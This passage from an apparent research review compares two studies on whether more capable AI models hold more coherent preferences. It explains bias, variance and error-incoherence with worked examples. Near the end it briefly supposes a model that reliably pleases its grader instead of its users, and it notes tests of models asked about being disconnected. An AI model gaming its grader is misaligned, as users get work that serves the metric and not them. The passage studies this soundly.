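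Mazeika and colleagues also found that more capable models tended to value more similar things, and they suggest that overlapping training data is the cause. Shared data could also raise knowledge and coherence together. In that case, the correlation between the two would reflect how developers currently train models, and might not hold for a model trained in another way.

Another reason for caution is the wide range of models, from very small ones that got around half of the MMLU questions right to some of the strongest of early 2025. Suppose a user is choosing among only the best models, whose capability scores vary a third as much. If the relation is otherwise the same, a correlation of 0.756 across the whole range falls to about 0.36 among those models. Capability would then predict only 13% of the variation in coherence, so a separate test of coherence would be well worth having.

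Comparing models of different sizes within one family avoids some of these problems. The developer usually trains them all in much the same way, so differences in training are less likely to explain the results. But this leaves even fewer models to compare.

### Steady mistakes and scattered ones

Even a model with coherent preferences may fail at tasks in an erratic way. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, examined whether models tend to repeat the same mistake or make different ones on different attempts. Suppose a model answers a four-option question 30 times. If it picks the same wrong option every time, its error is entirely *bias*, a steady departure from the right answer. If it moves between options, part of the error is *variance*, the scatter of its answers around their average. The two parts add up:

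error = bias² + variance.

The researchers define *error-incoherence* as the share of the error that comes from variance, over all the questions in a test:

error-incoherence = total variance / total error.

A score of 0 means that all the errors are systematic, and a score of 1 means that they are all random. The usual statistical version of this split compares copies of a model from separate training runs. Hägele and colleagues instead ran the same trained model repeatedly, with at least 30 samples per question in most experiments. For each question in the knowledge tests, they sampled three answers with each of ten different sets of example questions in the prompt.

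The score can rise while a model becomes more consistent, as in this comparison of a weak and a strong model.

| | Weak model | Strong model |
|---|---|---|
| Error | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Squared bias | 0.30 | 0.04 |
| Variance | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| Error-incoherence | 0.10/0.40 = 0.25 | 0.06/0.10 = 0.60 |

The strong model makes fewer systematic errors (bias) than the weak one, and its answers vary less (variance). Its error-incoherence is higher only because its bias fell faster than its variance. Calling it "more incoherent" could therefore mislead readers, because it behaves less erratically than the weak model.

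For programming tasks, the researchers scored each attempt by which unit tests the model's code passed. Oddly, this makes error-incoherence on a test equal to the pass rate. If the code passes the test in a share p of attempts, the error is 1 − p, the squared bias is (1 − p)² and the variance is p(1 − p). Error-incoherence is the variance divided by the error, which is p(1 − p)/(1 − p) = p. A model that raises its pass rate from 20% to 50% therefore also raises its error-incoherence from 0.2 to 0.5.

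Over many tests, the score also depends on how the model's successes are spread across them. A model that passes every test half of the time scores 0.5, while one that always passes half of the tests and always fails the rest scores 0, even though both have the same overall pass rate. Error-incoherence therefore falls as a model improves only if the model starts passing some tests every time while still failing others every time.

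### Longer reasoning and larger models

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and several sizes of Qwen3. The tasks included science questions (GPQA), general knowledge (MMLU), repairing real software (SWE-bench) and questions about how an AI system should behave, for instance when people want to disconnect it. On the science questions, the frontier models could give a probability for each option. A model with no information about the answer could assign 25% to each of the four options every time and show no variance. If its probabilities changed between attempts, the lack of information alone did not explain the change.

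Error-incoherence rose with reasoning length on all these tasks. Models reasoned longer on harder questions and got more of them wrong. A lower pass rate would by itself reduce error-incoherence on a unit test, so the arithmetic above doesn't explain the rise. The researchers also split the answers to each question into those with more reasoning than usual and those with less. Accuracy was similar in the two groups, but error-incoherence was much higher in the group with more reasoning.

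Long reasoning may be a symptom of inconsistency rather than its cause. A model that makes a mistake may need more steps to recover, so attempts that go wrong will tend to be longer. When the researchers gave models a larger reasoning budget, error-incoherence fell slightly for all of them except Sonnet 4. If longer reasoning caused inconsistency, error-incoherence should have risen.

The researchers measured each MMLU question's difficulty by how long Qwen3's 32-billion-parameter model reasoned about it, then compared Qwen3 models of different sizes. Larger models made fewer errors at every difficulty level. They also had lower error-incoherence on easy questions, but on the hardest questions it stayed level or rose with size. This last trend was noisy. As size increased, bias fell at similar rates on easy and hard questions, but variance fell much more slowly on the hard ones. Gemma 3 models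 followed the same pattern on MMLU, while Llama 3 models did not show the rise on the hardest questions.

The score can rise on hard questions because of progress, since a small model may fail a hard question the same way every time while a larger one gets it right on some attempts. The fall on easy questions means that the larger models' few remaining errors there were mostly consistent across attempts. Some of these errors may come from wrong answer keys, because a better model would answer those questions correctly every time and be marked wrong.

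Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the networks grew from about 47,000 weights to 5 million, bias fell much faster than variance. They conclude that the networks learned the right objective faster than they learned to follow it reliably over many steps. This resembles the gap between knowing and doing, although a network could also deviate from the right path because it calculates each step imprecisely.

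A survey of 15 people, first published in 2023, supports a broader version of the idea. Some participants ranked 60 people, animals, institutions and AI models by intelligence, and others ranked them by coherence, meaning how well a single goal explained their behaviour. Those ranked as more intelligent tended to rank as less coherent. To try to separate capability from its use, participants were told to judge intelligence without considering how effectively each one used it. But the survey measured impressions, and people may find a corporation's goals harder to guess than an ant's simply because a corporation does more things.

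### What scatter says about rationality

Error-incoherence does not measure how well a model uses its abilities. A model may repeat the same error because of a bad reasoning habit, but also because it lacks a fact, holds a false belief or has a different goal. Agent B, which always stops after one pass through the invoices, could make exactly the same errors every day and score 0 for incoherence. Errors that vary may come from careless work or from a calculation at the limit of the model's ability.

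But variance shows that some errors are recoverable. Hägele and colleagues averaged several of o4-mini's answers to each science question and found that variance fell in proportion to the number of answers, while bias stayed the same. If the strong model in the table averaged four answers, its variance would fall from 0.06 to 0.015 and its total error from 0.10 to 0.055, without further training. An agent that has time for four attempts but makes only one therefore leaves some of its capability unused, unless the improvement isn't worth the extra attempts. The method suits questions better than actions, because an agent that has already deleted a file can't average that action with other attempts.

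Hägele and colleagues expect the failures of very capable systems to resemble industrial accidents more than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Their experiments support this only for tasks that have a clear right answer and for which training rewarded that answer. They acknowledge that if developers reward the wrong thing, the resulting bias could become the main source of error as other errors shrink. For example, a model that reliably pleases its grader instead of its users might make almost no errors by the grader's standard but would err consistently by the users' standard.

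### Stable preferences and erratic work

*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika et al.) reports that more capable models are more coherent, meaning that their stated preferences agree better with each other. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele et al.) reports that more capable models are sometimes not more coherent, but the two results are compatible because the second paper measures coherence by the share of a model's errors on tasks that comes from variation between attempts.

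A model could easily have both properties. It might prefer working software to broken software in every comparison but write code that fails in a different place each time. Its preferences would be coherent even though its errors were mostly random.

The two studies also treat scatter in a model's answers differently. Mazeika and colleagues combined 20 answers for each pair before looking for a ranking. If a model chose the kayak over the mug in 16 of 20 answers, the other four would lower its average confidence but would not put the kayak below the mug. The models they tested answered with a single letter, while Hägele and colleagues found the most scatter where models reasoned at length. One-letter choices between objects are probably closer to the easy questions, on which larger models were more coherent in both studies.

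The methods would sometimes classify the same behaviour differently. When asked about being disconnected, Sonnet 4 switched between two answers on almost every attempt. Hägele and colleagues, who chose this example for its unusually high variance, count the switching as incoherence. Mazeika and colleagues' method would record an even split and might treat the model as indifferent, which is a rational attitude. One could distinguish indifference from incoherence by making one option slightly better. An indifferent model should then choose the improved option nearly every time, while a model that answers erratically would keep switching.

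### Evidence from newer models

Both studies used models that are no longer current. The newest models in *Utility Engineering* included GPT-4o and Grok 2, and *The Hot Mess of AI* tested no models newer than the first half of 2025. MMLU is also a poor measure of today's strongest models, because they get nearly all of its questions right, so their scores hardly differ.

Studies of newer models give mixed results, but two suggest that consistency improves with capability or with the computation a model can use. In one, GPT-5.2 followed a single ranking of moral principles more consistently than the four other models tested. In the other, four frontier models from 2026 made choices between gambles that more closely matched the prices they set on them when they reasoned more.

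Persistence looks different in Zheng and colleagues' AutoLab runs, where the two models that improved their work fastest stopped early and gained least. Across all seven models, the rank correlation between speed and gain is −0.57. With so few models, the true correlation could plausibly lie anywhere between −0.93 and 0.32, and stopping early itself makes a model look faster. Still, these runs are hard to reconcile with a general rule that stronger agents make better use of their abilities.

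A more informative study would measure the same component skills, full task and stopping decisions across several sizes of one model family. If larger models scored higher and also came closer to the performance their own skills allowed, that would be direct evidence that rationality rises with capability.
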